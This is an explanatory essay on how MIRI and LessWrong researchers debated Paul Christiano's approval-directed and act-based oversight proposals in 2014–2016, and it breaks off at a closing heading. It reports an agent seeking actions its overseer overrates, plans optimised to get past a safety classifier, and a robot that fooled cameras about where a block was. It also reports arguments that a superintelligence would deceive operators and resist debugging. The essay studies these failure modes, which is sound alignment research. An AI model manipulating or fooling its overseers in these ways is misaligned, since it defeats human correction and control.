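# How MIRI and LessWrong researchers received learning-based oversight proposals before 2017

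## What was proposed, and who was discussing it?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that acts as people intend, even when it is more capable than its builders. In 2014 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began publishing proposals for solving it with ordinary machine learning. Developers would train a machine to take actions that an overseer approves of, rather than give it human values written in a formal language. The overseer would be a person, possibly helped by other AI systems, and the machine would learn from that person's judgments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and contributors to the discussion site LessWrong spent the next two years examining these proposals, mostly in comment threads and short posts.

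Much of what they wrote makes sense only in light of MIRI's own plans, because MIRI had committed that same year to a very different way of working.

### MIRI and its agenda in 2014

MIRI was a very small organization. According to its *2014 review* (2015), it began that year with one full-time technical researcher and received about $1.24 million in donations during the year. For most of its history it had worked on strategy, community building and rationality training, before turning to technical research in early 2013.

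MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished system. In October 2013 they argued the point with Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said that the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that a safe system would need a different architecture from the start, much as autopilot software does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, added that people might reuse individual parts of such a system but probably could not make the whole fit a safe design. Steinhardt disagreed. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers did, the later in development they could apply it. Part of the argument over Christiano's proposals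 had therefore begun, among other people, before he made them.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) turned MIRI's outlook into a research programme. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Malo Bourgon explained in *2015 in review* (2016) that MIRI later changed the title to make clear that the agenda takes one specific approach and that others are possible.

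The agenda starts from three questions about any agent smarter than its makers. How can they build one that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they specify goals worth pursuing? And since early versions will contain mistakes, how can they ensure that the agent helps them correct it? Soares and Fallenstein devoted most of the agenda to the first question, which they called highly reliable agent design, because it yielded the most problems that researchers could work on right away.

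Soares and Fallenstein defended this order of work with an analogy from chess. Nobody can search the complete game tree, but a programmer who lacks the idea of one cannot explain why any shortcut should work. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about a supposed chess-playing automaton and argued carefully that no machine could play chess at all. Claude Shannon described the idealised solution in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for computing and chess. They held that testing and a gut feeling that a system would keep working were not enough when failure could be catastrophic.

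Four topics made up this core:

- *Realistic world-models* concern an agent that is itself part of the world it learns about. One puzzle here is how an agent told to produce diamond, defined by its atomic structure, would find "diamond" in a learned model of physics that might not contain atoms.
- *Decision theory* is the study of idealised procedures for choosing.
- *Logical uncertainty* concerns reasoning about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to work out. A reasoner who has seen many digits of π, to take Malo Bourgon's illustration, should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often without a proof.
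- *Vingean reflection* asks how an agent can justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

Soares and Fallenstein also limited themselves to problems that people could not safely delegate to machines. They pointed out that an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers should not be trusted to design a way of removing those reasons. Christiano's plans relied heavily on AI systems helping people to oversee other AI systems, a process he later developed into "amplification", so the two programmes differed on which problems researchers had to solve themselves.

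MIRI's agenda included value learning (having AI learn human values) and corrigibility (an AI's disposition to accept correction), the topics closest to Christiano's. Malo Bourgon recorded that in 2015 value learning was a low priority for MIRI and corrigibility a medium one, and that MIRI made limited progress on both.

### The people and the places

Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher at the start of 2014. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (also spelled Benja) joined him that April. MIRI introduced Fallenstein as a participant in four earlier workshops with several new results to her name, and Soares as someone who had worked through much of its reading list in time for a December 2013 workshop, which he attended while an engineer at Google. About a year after joining, Soares became executive director, as *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* (2015) announced,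 and left full-time research.

Three other people at MIRI appear repeatedly in the debate, and all of them joined after Christiano had published his first proposal. According to Malo Bourgon, Patrick LaVictoire joined in March 2015, Jessica Taylor in August and Andrew Critch in September. Taylor matters most here because she went on to lead MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda.

Christiano collaborated with MIRI but was not an employee. Bourgon counts three people on the research team before the hires of 2015 (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares), and his review mentions Christiano only as a co-author. The distinction was not strict, though. When Karnofsky asked in the 2013 conversation what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser answered much as he might have for a member of staff. He said Christiano was extending a result from a MIRI workshop, had just spoken about it at Harvard and was writing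 it up for a journal.

That result came out of a workshop in November 2012. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists its authors as Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four found that such a language can still contain a function that assigns probabilities to the language's sentences and is almost entirely accurate about its own assignments. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two given fractions, the system is certain that it does. MIRI wanted results of this kind because an AI that redesigns itself has to reason about its own reasoning.

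A second collaboration began at a workshop in April 2013. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Christiano, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and their co-authors used provability logic to design programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate. They thanked Critch and Wei Dai, among others, for comments. In 2015, Christiano, Fallenstein and Taylor published work on reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents reason about equally powerful agents without paradox.

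Christiano had contributed to the agent foundations programme, so when he came to doubt that alignment depended on it, his critics could not easily attribute this to unfamiliarity.

Wei Dai, an independent thinker also outside MIRI, had proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong. In this theory, an agent picks the best overall policy instead of the best act at each moment. MIRI's preferred decision theory in 2015 was a slightly modified version of it. Dai's questions to Christiano tended to come from a different angle than Yudkowsky's, and several of the most searching exchanges in the record are between Dai and Christiano.

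The discussion was spread over four places. Christiano posted his proposals on his blog, *AI Control*, and revised them publicly as he changed his mind. Many of the same texts also appeared on Arbital, a website for explanations and debate that Yudkowsky had conceived. Its builder recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Yudkowsky brought him the idea around the summer of 2014 and that he at first said no. Yudkowsky published his own alignment articles there, so readers could find his vocabulary and Christiano's proposals on the same site.

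The third venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, was more technical. MIRI opened it to the public in March 2015, after running it privately for several months, for work on MIRI's agenda and similar problems (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Christiano was among the early contributors, with a post on self-improvement as a research problem, and Fallenstein had already written there about predictors that do not try to manipulate people. MIRI's researchers and collaborators made 139 posts on the forum in 2015. The fourth venue was LessWrong, where activity in 2015 was a fraction of its former level, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. LessWrong recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017.

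MIRI's research staff grew from one person to six over these two years, and each wrote as an individual, often in quick replies to other comments. MIRI as an institution took no official position on Christiano's early proposals, so "MIRI's view" below usually means the view of one or two named people.

### The approval-directed rule

In a 2014 text preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The expectation is over Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's rating.

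Researchers in the field usually pictured a goal-directed agent, which chooses the action it expects to bring about the best outcome according to its goal. Arthur has no such goal, but consequences still affect Arthur's choices through Hugh, who is supposed to rate an action higher when he expects better results from it.

Christiano himself pointed out the obvious drawback of this. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of his choices. At chess, he will play moves that Hugh would consider good, which may not be the best ones.

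Hugh does not have to do the rating himself. Arthur predicts it, so one Hugh can oversee a great many Arthurs while doing something else. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had computers, assistants, hindsight and far more time to think than any real decision would allow. Hugh can rate very small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, and a machine that makes billions of well-judged small decisions might play far better than he does. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a stronger successor. Christiano expected the overseer and the agent to grow together in this way, and in 2016 he developed the idea into an explicit scheme called ALBA.

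How Arthur would estimate Hugh's approval depended on what AI turned out to be like. If a system could answer questions in ordinary language, its makers could ask it what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. If it understood only exact mathematical statements, they would need a formal definition of Hugh's considered approval. Christiano had sketched some and was "pretty hesitant" about them. The hardest case he considered, and the closest to modern machine learning, was a system that learns only from examples. In that case, Arthur acts at each step on his best prediction of that step's approval score. Hugh can later enter a score for any action at any past time, and Arthur updates on it. Christiano thought this approach was promising but did not want to use it where the stakes were high.

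He claimed several advantages over goal-directed designs, the first being that approval-direction avoids lock-in. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal, a wrong decision theory or a bad starting assumption about probabilities has no reason to change it. An approval-directed agent makes almost no such commitments. When something unforeseen happens, it does what its overseer would most approve of then, which could include repairing its own reasoning or even replacing the overseer.

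About a year later he applied this claim to MIRI's agenda. In the essay preserved as Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he went through the agenda's problems and argued that an approval-directed agent would not need built-in solutions to them. If the best available decision theory recommended something plainly repugnant, the overseer would rate the act badly and the agent would not perform it. The argument depends on the overseer recognising that the act is repugnant, so it relies much more on the quality of human judgment and less on the theory of agents.

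Another advantage was that mistakes would do less damage. In Christiano's phrase, the design would "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after only a superficial look, Arthur behaves lackadaisically and people notice, rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values with full force. A goal-directed agent with a misspecified goal, by contrast, works against its users and has a motive to hide that it is doing so.

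The apathetic overseer is a fairly easy test because his ratings carry little information for a capable agent to exploit. An overseer who makes a specific mistake is more dangerous. Christiano also pointed out that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises his rating might seek out exactly those actions.

His essay on abstract approval-direction added a third claim, that an overseer needs to know less to judge an action than to judge a possible future. A goal-directed design requires somebody to judge whether a possible future is good, which might mean evaluating billions of years of history in a very unfamiliar world. To judge an action, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. If an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer does not have to find out where the diamond is, only which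 box is the better bet on the AI's evidence. People in an office can make such judgments with the help of AI assistants, so developers can collect their answers and train on them. Christiano thought that this turned alignment schemes from speculation into "something we could literally build today".

### Approval on the inside

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might run a calculation because it will help him predict them well. He would then have a goal after all, in his internal decisions. Christiano replied that these decisions could be approval-directed too. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate *running that calculation* highly.

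This removes an inconsistency, and it was also Christiano's answer to the problem of an overseer who makes specific mistakes. An agent that only maximises Hugh's approval has reason to search for actions that Hugh overrates. If Hugh's approval also governs how the agent searches, it does not start that search, because Hugh would disapprove of looking for errors in his judgment.

Working out whether Hugh would approve of a step itself takes steps, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. Christiano conceded that the idea stops making sense at the lowest level, where a program moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction. But he noted that the same is true of goal-directed systems, whose lowest-level operations don't refer to the goal either. In both kinds of machine, a person or a learning process has picked simple routines because they tend to serve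 the larger purpose. He described a function from his own programming that had to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could have labelled examples with the method he would pick and trained a model to predict his choice, which would have made the model a tiny approval-directed component.

By the later essay he had distinguished two standards for internal decisions. Under the first, every internal decision serves the rating of the final action. Under the second, each has its own rating function, which reflects what the overseer would think of that decision. He preferred the second where it was feasible, but suspected that even the first would cause little trouble. In 2014 he had written that probably the most important open question about the proposal was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour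 inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

### The bridge

Even with a well-meaning overseer and an honest agent, much depends on how the overseer uses the rating scale. Christiano showed this with the example of a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if he drives across, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it is sound.

Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to every other action. Arthur believes there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and kill his passengers, so he expects crossing to score 0.99 and a detour to score 0.01. He therefore crosses, although neither he nor Hugh wants to take that risk.

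Hugh can repair this by grading outcomes according to how good or bad they are. Say that he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse, and 0.995 to a detour in either case. (The 0.995 is an illustrative figure, not one of Christiano's.)

| Rating scheme | Action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action gets 1, the rest 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
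| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect outcomes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Crossing has the same expected score under both schemes, but the detour now scores slightly higher, so Arthur chooses the detour. If Hugh had rated the detour 0.98, Arthur would have crossed. On a scale from 0 to 1, with catastrophe at 0, the rating for a safe alternative has to exceed one minus the probability of catastrophe. For a risk of one in a million, the rating has to be accurate to the sixth decimal place, which no human rater could manage reliably.

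Christiano's other fix avoids the decimals. Hugh can rate actions by what was best given Arthur's information, and give the crossing a low rating for being reckless even when Hugh knows that the bridge would have held. Christiano advised overseers to use both fixes. He added that either is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering.

### From approval to act-based agents

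Christiano soon came to treat approval-directed agents as one kind of act-based agent, his term for agents guided by people's short-term preferences about what the agent should do rather than by a long-term goal for the world. The class also includes imitating agents, which do what they predict their overseer would do in their place, and agents that watch people and infer their fairly narrow, practical wishes about the agent's behaviour. In his essay on abstract approval-direction, he argued that preferences over an AI's behaviour should be easier to infer than preferences over possible worlds, because the inference need not first correct for every human limitation.

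The wider class gave Christiano more options, and he moved between the variants as objections came in. An agent that imitates people, for example, does not search for whatever will score best with a human judge, so there is less danger that it will find a way to fool the judge. But it has trouble with tasks that people do badly, or that a machine could do only in a very inhuman way. Critics who had an argument against one variant sometimes found that he was by then defending another.

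### What both sides took for granted

Christiano and his critics agreed on many points that most AI researchers of the time would have disputed. The first was the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist that pursue any kind of goal. It supports this with a thought experiment in which an alien offers humanity a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, so the reasoning this takes does not depend on caring about anything nobler. An AI therefore can't be counted on to become benevolent as it becomes more intelligent.

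The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the observation that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. For example, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a superintelligent agent would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using, to deceive its operators and to resist their attempts to debug it. Christiano accepted this about goal-directed systems and gave it as his reason for looking at another kind.

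Yudkowsky used the term *edge instantiation* for a further worry, that the highest-scoring solution to a plausible-looking objective tends to be extreme and unwanted. In the stock example, a powerful optimiser is told to make people smile, and the best solution by that measure may be to paralyse their faces in a grin. Soares and Fallenstein gave a real, small-scale example. Researchers had set a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and the algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This solution met the specification, but it would not have been possible in a simulation of the circuit alone.

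*Patch resistance* is the claim that adding a rule against each bad solution as it comes to light does not work well. If the designers forbid the paralysed grin, the optimiser moves on to the next-best solution, perhaps a drug, which is likely to be nearly as bad, and it will still have bad options that they did not foresee. Approval-direction can look like a way around this, because the overseer judges each plan as it comes up, so nobody has to list the prohibitions in advance.

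But the overseer's approval is also a score, and Arthur picks whatever maximises it. Christiano acknowledged that a system that cares about reward signals has an incentive to manipulate them. An approval-directed system would have that incentive only when a person was looking at its proposed action, he wrote, but seeing the action might itself distort the person's judgment. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

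## Could an AI safely act on predictions of what people would say?

An approval-directed agent acts on predictions of how its overseer would rate each action and rarely consults the overseer, so its safety depends partly on what happens when a prediction is wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in December 2015, in eleven comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows orders. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask people what to do, while Christiano thought it could usually guess what they would say.

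### Genies and sovereigns

The two men used terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *sovereign* is an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals for the world. A *genie*, or task-directed AI, carries out limited orders from people and can check with them as it works. An order is limited if a bounded amount of effort can complete it, as with "paint this car pink" but not "make as many pink cars as possible."

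Yudkowsky argued that genies might be easier to make safe than sovereigns. A genie can question its users before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its makers also have less to explain. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it may be simpler than describing everything that people value. According to Arbital, choosing a genie over a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is a lasting temptation for the users, who hold great power for as long as the genie works for them.

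In the comments, Yudkowsky compared two scenarios. In the first, people give a genie a short-term objective and a general instruction to be conservative and avoid unnecessary effects. The genie describes its plan and the probable consequences, people check them, and the genie goes ahead. People look at the results before asking for anything more. In the second, a sovereign works out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed (which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition) and does whatever seems best in the long term.

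He thought it very plausible that the genie was much easier to build safely than a sovereign. But he also gave some probability to a more pessimistic view, that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all. In that case, a sovereign might be only 1% harder.

### Asking and predicting

An earlier version of the article had defined a genie as an AI that relies mainly on people's ability to find short-term strategies with long-term value. Christiano, who was not defending sovereigns, pointed out that all his act-based agents would be genies under this definition. Yudkowsky replied that the difference lay in who does the long-range thinking. A genie's users work out which short-term goals will turn out well, and the genie pursues those goals. An act-based agent, as he understood it, would have to go through the users' reasoning itself to predict which strategies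 they would approve of.

Christiano thought the main difference between a genie and an act-based agent was that the genie asks people for its instructions, while the act-based agent predicts what a person would say if asked. Both get their objectives from people, and people's preferences also govern how they carry them out. In the Arbital thread, he wrote that the genie's only advantage was that it made no prediction errors about people.

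Christiano thought this advantage was small and took a great deal of human effort to get. A genie needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. To decide well, that person may need to consult other AI systems, which need human decisions too. If, for illustration, every decision required ten consultations, three levels of consultation would leave people with a thousand questions to answer. He therefore expected the human effort to grow exponentially, so that genies would soon be too slow to compete with machines that guessed instead of asking.

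He also doubted that a genie could work without predictions, because to follow an instruction such as "do no harm", it has to predict what its user would call a harm.

Christiano described a *pseudo-genie*, a modified version of a genie that behaves safely when people are involved. Wherever the original genie would consult a person or give them a chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise it predicts the person's response and acts as if it had received it. If the genie is safe and the pseudo-genie is not, the problem must come from replacing real responses with predicted ones.

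### The burrito

Yudkowsky began his reply to the remark about prediction errors with "Well, YES." He thought that training a machine to predict people correctly in all cases was probably far harder than getting a cautious genie to make a burrito. The genie would not need to know what people would think about how AI burrito-making would affect society in the long term, or whether making a burrito was truly the right thing to do. It would make the burrito, avoid needless side effects and report any large effects it expected, so that people could check them.

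He did not think this was easy either. He wrote that a naive version of the instruction to avoid side effects would end with "the whole universe maximized to minimize 'impact'". But he thought it more likely than not that building a sovereign, and knowing that one had built it, would be a lot harder.

A few months later, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, described the research problems behind the example. One was *conservatism*. After seeing twenty burritos, the AI should make a twenty-first very like them, so that nobody has to think of including a poisonous burrito as a bad example. Another was *low impact*. Deciding which effects are bad takes detailed knowledge of human values, but Yudkowsky hoped that "big" would be a simpler idea than "bad". An AI that avoided all big effects, or checked them with its user, would avoid the big bad ones too. He listed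 ways this could go wrong, such as the AI editing people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done.

Christiano doubted that any of this was easier than prediction, and another Arbital article, *Humean degree of freedom*, gives him some support. It uses almost the same instruction as an example of a hidden difficulty. Which effects are "important" depends on what one cares about, so an AI told to report any important impacts has to do a calculation that depends on its users' preferences. Yudkowsky had a partial answer, because he allowed his genie to report too much. He was willing to accept needless checks to avoid trusting the machine's idea of harm. Neither man estimated how many checks people would face or whether they could find the serious ones among them.

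In the burrito example, Christiano suggested that the AI keep a range of hypotheses about what the word means and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object it can devise. He thought a learning system could be cautious in this way without special design if developers had a reliable process for judging burritos. He conceded that building such a process would require solving several big research problems.

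### Harmless mistakes and fatal ones

Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano, "overly inspired by this decade's algorithms", saw every kind of prediction about people as equally difficult. He added that this was probably a strawman, and Christiano agreed that it was. Christiano wrote in the Arbital thread that machines could already predict some things about people and would not predict others until humans were obsolete. He fully expected errors but claimed that "the resulting failures don't look malignant".

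Both men worried in particular that a capable machine would pursue goals alien to its makers. Christiano did not see how a misprediction would cause that. In his view, an AI that misjudges its user will for a while do things the user doesn't quite want, which is regrettable but much like any other mistake at a task. Anyone who thinks the mistake is catastrophic, he argued, has to explain how it leads to an alien goal.

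Christiano used his own death as a test case. A pseudo-genie that predicts his instructions should not predict one that foreseeably gets him killed, except in unusual circumstances or where he has agreed to it. It doesn't need a complete account of human values or a subtle definition of dying to get this right. He asked whether losing control of one's machines was so much subtler than dying that an AI that got death right would get loss of control wrong.

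In an essay on act-based agents, also on Arbital, he compared the safe outcomes to a crater with the right interpretation of human preferences at its centre. He wrote that developers "just need to land in the crater", because an agent with a wrong interpretation nearby would still ask users what they want and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually lead it to the right one.

Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's objection to the essay in a comment beneath it. A system that predicts people might learn the general rule that people take and approve of actions that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. If it got the rule roughly right but filled in the values, the starting probabilities or the decision theory slightly differently from people, it might predict that they would endorse an irreversible, even lethal, act because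 that act scores highest by the learned standard.

Christiano was unimpressed. He thought such a prediction looks "comically bad" to a human, so what matters is how hard it is for a machine to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain. He conceded that the problem might seem obvious only because we are humans predicting humans. This is a large concession, because the dispute is about a machine's predictions.

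Another commenter, Ryan Carey, argued that the crater exists only for some agents. If an agent picks from roughly the range of things people do, actions close to good ones will probably be good too. If it searches all possible actions for the best-scoring one, edge instantiation returns, and the agent may choose something no person would have thought of. Christiano had made a similar exception. He expected that a classifier trained to spot instructions with a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection would catch most of the objectionable ones. But he thought the classifier might fail if something were optimising plans to get past it, and that such optimisation should "never ever happen".

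Carey's distinction remains relevant. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines several arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including two from Yudkowsky and one from Christiano, and concludes that they fail. This conclusion does not cover an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval.

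### When the prediction is right and the user dies

Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" to the test case, meaning that he thought a pseudo-genie might predict instructions that lead to its user's death. He feared that early genies might make prediction errors that no sensible person would make about another person. As for later genies, he objected that Christiano had not shown that every fatal outcome would involve a prediction error.

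Christiano himself had noted that an agent which maximises approval might seek out actions that its overseer overrates. If one of those actions would kill the overseer, the agent would correctly predict that he would say yes. Better prediction wouldn't help, because the error is in the overseer's judgment. Yudkowsky did not think that Christiano had presented a design which did useful things and killed people only when it was factually mistaken. He wrote in the Arbital thread that such a design would be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI", his name for the whole problem.

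Christiano later relayed a small example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, in which search exploited a gap in what a system could observe. Her robot was supposed to put a block into a slot. Instead, it placed the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, when the block was actually far away. Christiano thought her team had then fixed the problem by giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. The example supports Yudkowsky's view that optimisers readily find such gaps. It also fits Christiano's optimism, because people noticed the trick and fixed the problem easily, though this robot had no way to stop them from noticing.

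Yudkowsky also forecast how the argument would continue. He would point out that a design seeks out plans approved by mistake, Christiano would mention an extra layer of recursion that prevents it, and they would go back and forth. If Christiano ever specified every variable, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an idealised agent, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that the design killed its operator, and expected Christiano to disagree on grounds that were not purely mathematical. Yudkowsky later made much the same complaint about "free variables" in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he wrote that he could see no consistent way of setting them all at once that made the scheme work.

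Whether this objection applies to the pseudo-genie depends on which genie it copies. A machine that predicts its next order and obeys it has no reason to search for plans that its user would wrongly accept. But Yudkowsky's genie also submits plans for people to check. If the pseudo-genie checks its plans against a predicted person, it can privately try millions until one passes, whereas a real person would notice how many plans it was submitting.

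### Settings that do not correct themselves

Christiano also concluded from his argument that a machine better than people at everything, including reasoning about people, would have no reason to involve actual people. In Yudkowsky's scheme, he suggested, people supply an ability that early AI happens to lack, whereas researchers on AI control usually expect people to supply the goals.

Yudkowsky also argued for keeping people involved because they may have better settings on their *reflectively consistent degrees of freedom*. These are features, such as values or a decision theory, that an agent would see no reason to change even if people think them wrong. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines the term more exactly. The choice between properties X₁ and X₂ is such a degree of freedom if a self-modifying AI with X₁ would want to keep X₁, and one with X₂ would,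 other things being equal, turn itself only into designs that also have X₂.

Wrong values are the standard example of a fault that an AI would not correct by itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and does not want them now. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would refuse to have that goal removed for a similar reason. By contrast, an AI that is bad at poker or does not understand general relativity will probably correct these faults without help as it improves itself, since they get in the way of whatever it is trying to do.

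Yudkowsky grouped decision theories and priors with values. Priors are the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. An agent with a strange prior may give in to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone threatens harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. Learning more physics would not necessarily fix this. Yudkowsky concluded that people have to stay involved even with a machine that is superhuman at answering well-specified questions, because it might apply its skill to the wrong ends if it had to come up with all its own instructions.

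Christiano agreed that such settings do not correct themselves, and called the concept useful. He thought researchers could either work out the correct settings and build them in, or build a system that defers to people's judgments or to the judgments they would reach on reflection. He preferred deference because an AI has to defer to people about values anyway, and the same techniques should cover decision theories and priors. But deference still relies on predicting people's judgments. Christiano acknowledged in the December thread that these predictions also depend on a prior, so they "almost but not quite" avoid the difficulty.

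### The weak claim and the strong claim

By this point Yudkowsky suspected a basic misunderstanding. Christiano seemed to him to be taking the whole problem of Friendly AI as solved in a single step of his argument. Christiano said that he was arguing for something narrower. If developers had an AI that worked well with human involvement, they could make one that worked well with very little, as long as it could predict people well enough. He stated this in the Arbital thread as two claims:

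- *The weak claim:* a pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie fails catastrophically.
- *The strong claim:* if the human behaves sensibly, a pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or the real genie fails catastrophically.

The weak claim is almost true by definition, since a pseudo-genie that always predicts correctly gets the same answers as the genie. But it is of limited use, because no predictor is always correct. The strong claim matters more because, if it holds, developers can tolerate ordinary, understandable errors and need to rule out only the glaring ones.

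Christiano set aside the difficulty that the AI might come to believe it was inside a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the human. The AI would then predict the superintelligence's answers instead of the human's, and its predictions would look absurd to outside observers.

In his reply of 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", and then described what could go wrong. A person who has answered 99 questions remembers them when answering the hundredth. If the pseudo-genie simulated the first 99 answers, the person it asks the hundredth question has never seen the earlier ones and may answer differently. The pseudo-genie might also present its plans to people differently from the genie, which would create new opportunities to steer them towards saying yes.

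His objection to the strong claim began with the phrase "obviously and badly wrong", which he thought had to mean wrong by human standards. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the person is appalled by such a gross error, because red is nothing like white. Yet the prediction was a reasonable guess for a statistician who had seen only the first nine answers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of a tenth "red" at 10 in 11.

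The hidden contents of the barrels stand for people's values and other settings that past answers do not fully reveal. Yudkowsky thought the reason to keep people involved was that even a good model of their past answers might wrongly predict what they would find objectionable.

One natural fix is for the AI to ask people whenever it is unsure. A remaining doubt of 1 in 11 would be ample reason to ask before an irreversible act. Christiano's pseudo-genie consults people at random, but his argument also allows it to consult them more often when it is in doubt. The fix fails if the AI does not realise that the tenth barrel differs in a way that matters, and is as confident about it as about the others. A few months later, in another Arbital exchange, Yudkowsky worried that tests would miss this kind of mistake. A learner may appear to have mastered a concept only because its test questions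 resemble its training questions, and the critical situation may resemble neither.

### A remark made once in a hundred rounds

Errors can also be too small to notice one at a time. Yudkowsky first imagined a genie that has a person check a plan from ten different angles. On any single check, it is quite reasonable to predict that the person will miss a problem in the plan, although in practice people usually catch it on at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 40% chance of catching it on each check. A miss is then the most likely result every time, so a pseudo-genie that always assumes the most likely result will predict ten misses. If the checks were independent, a real person would miss the problem on all ten only 0.6% of the time.

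Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely. The checks that people miss tend to occur together, so where the pseudo-genie fails, the real genie probably fails as well. He was more worried about the general pattern, in which small, systematic differences add up to a catastrophe. He asked Christiano to imagine an important thing that a person would say in at least 1 of every 100 rounds of commands. Failing to predict it in any given round is reasonable, because silence is the most likely outcome. But if nobody says it in any of the 100 rounds, the result is catastrophic.

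If the rounds are independent and a real person has a 1% chance of making the remark in each, the chance that the person never makes it in 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 1,000 rounds, that chance falls to about 0.004%. A predictor that always picks the most likely answer never makes the remark, however many rounds there are. Occasionally consulting the real person hardly helps. If the pseudo-genie does so in 1 round out of 100, the chance that it receives the remark within 100 rounds is only about 1%.

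Much of this gap comes from always choosing the most likely answer. A pseudo-genie that sampled answers in proportion to their predicted probabilities would produce the remark about as often as a person does. Christiano's classifier, with its 1% threshold for objections, would also catch such a remark if it were an objection. Both remedies need accurate estimates of rare responses, which are hard to learn because there are few examples.

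Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply differently. In his own version of the case, the rounds are not independent, because the person reliably makes the remark at least once. If the person hasn't made it in the first 99 rounds, they will very probably make it in the hundredth. Leaving it out then is a big prediction error, which the strong claim already allows for.

He had two answers. First, a system with only partial coverage of human behaviour might still make this error, since it has to keep track of what the person has left unsaid for 99 rounds. Second, there might be no final round, and things might get gradually worse over a million simulated rounds, with no single moment when silence became an obvious mistake. The second answer is a serious problem for the strong claim, which would need to cover errors across a whole sequence of predictions as well as in each one. Christiano did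 not address the example in his last comment.

### What they agreed on

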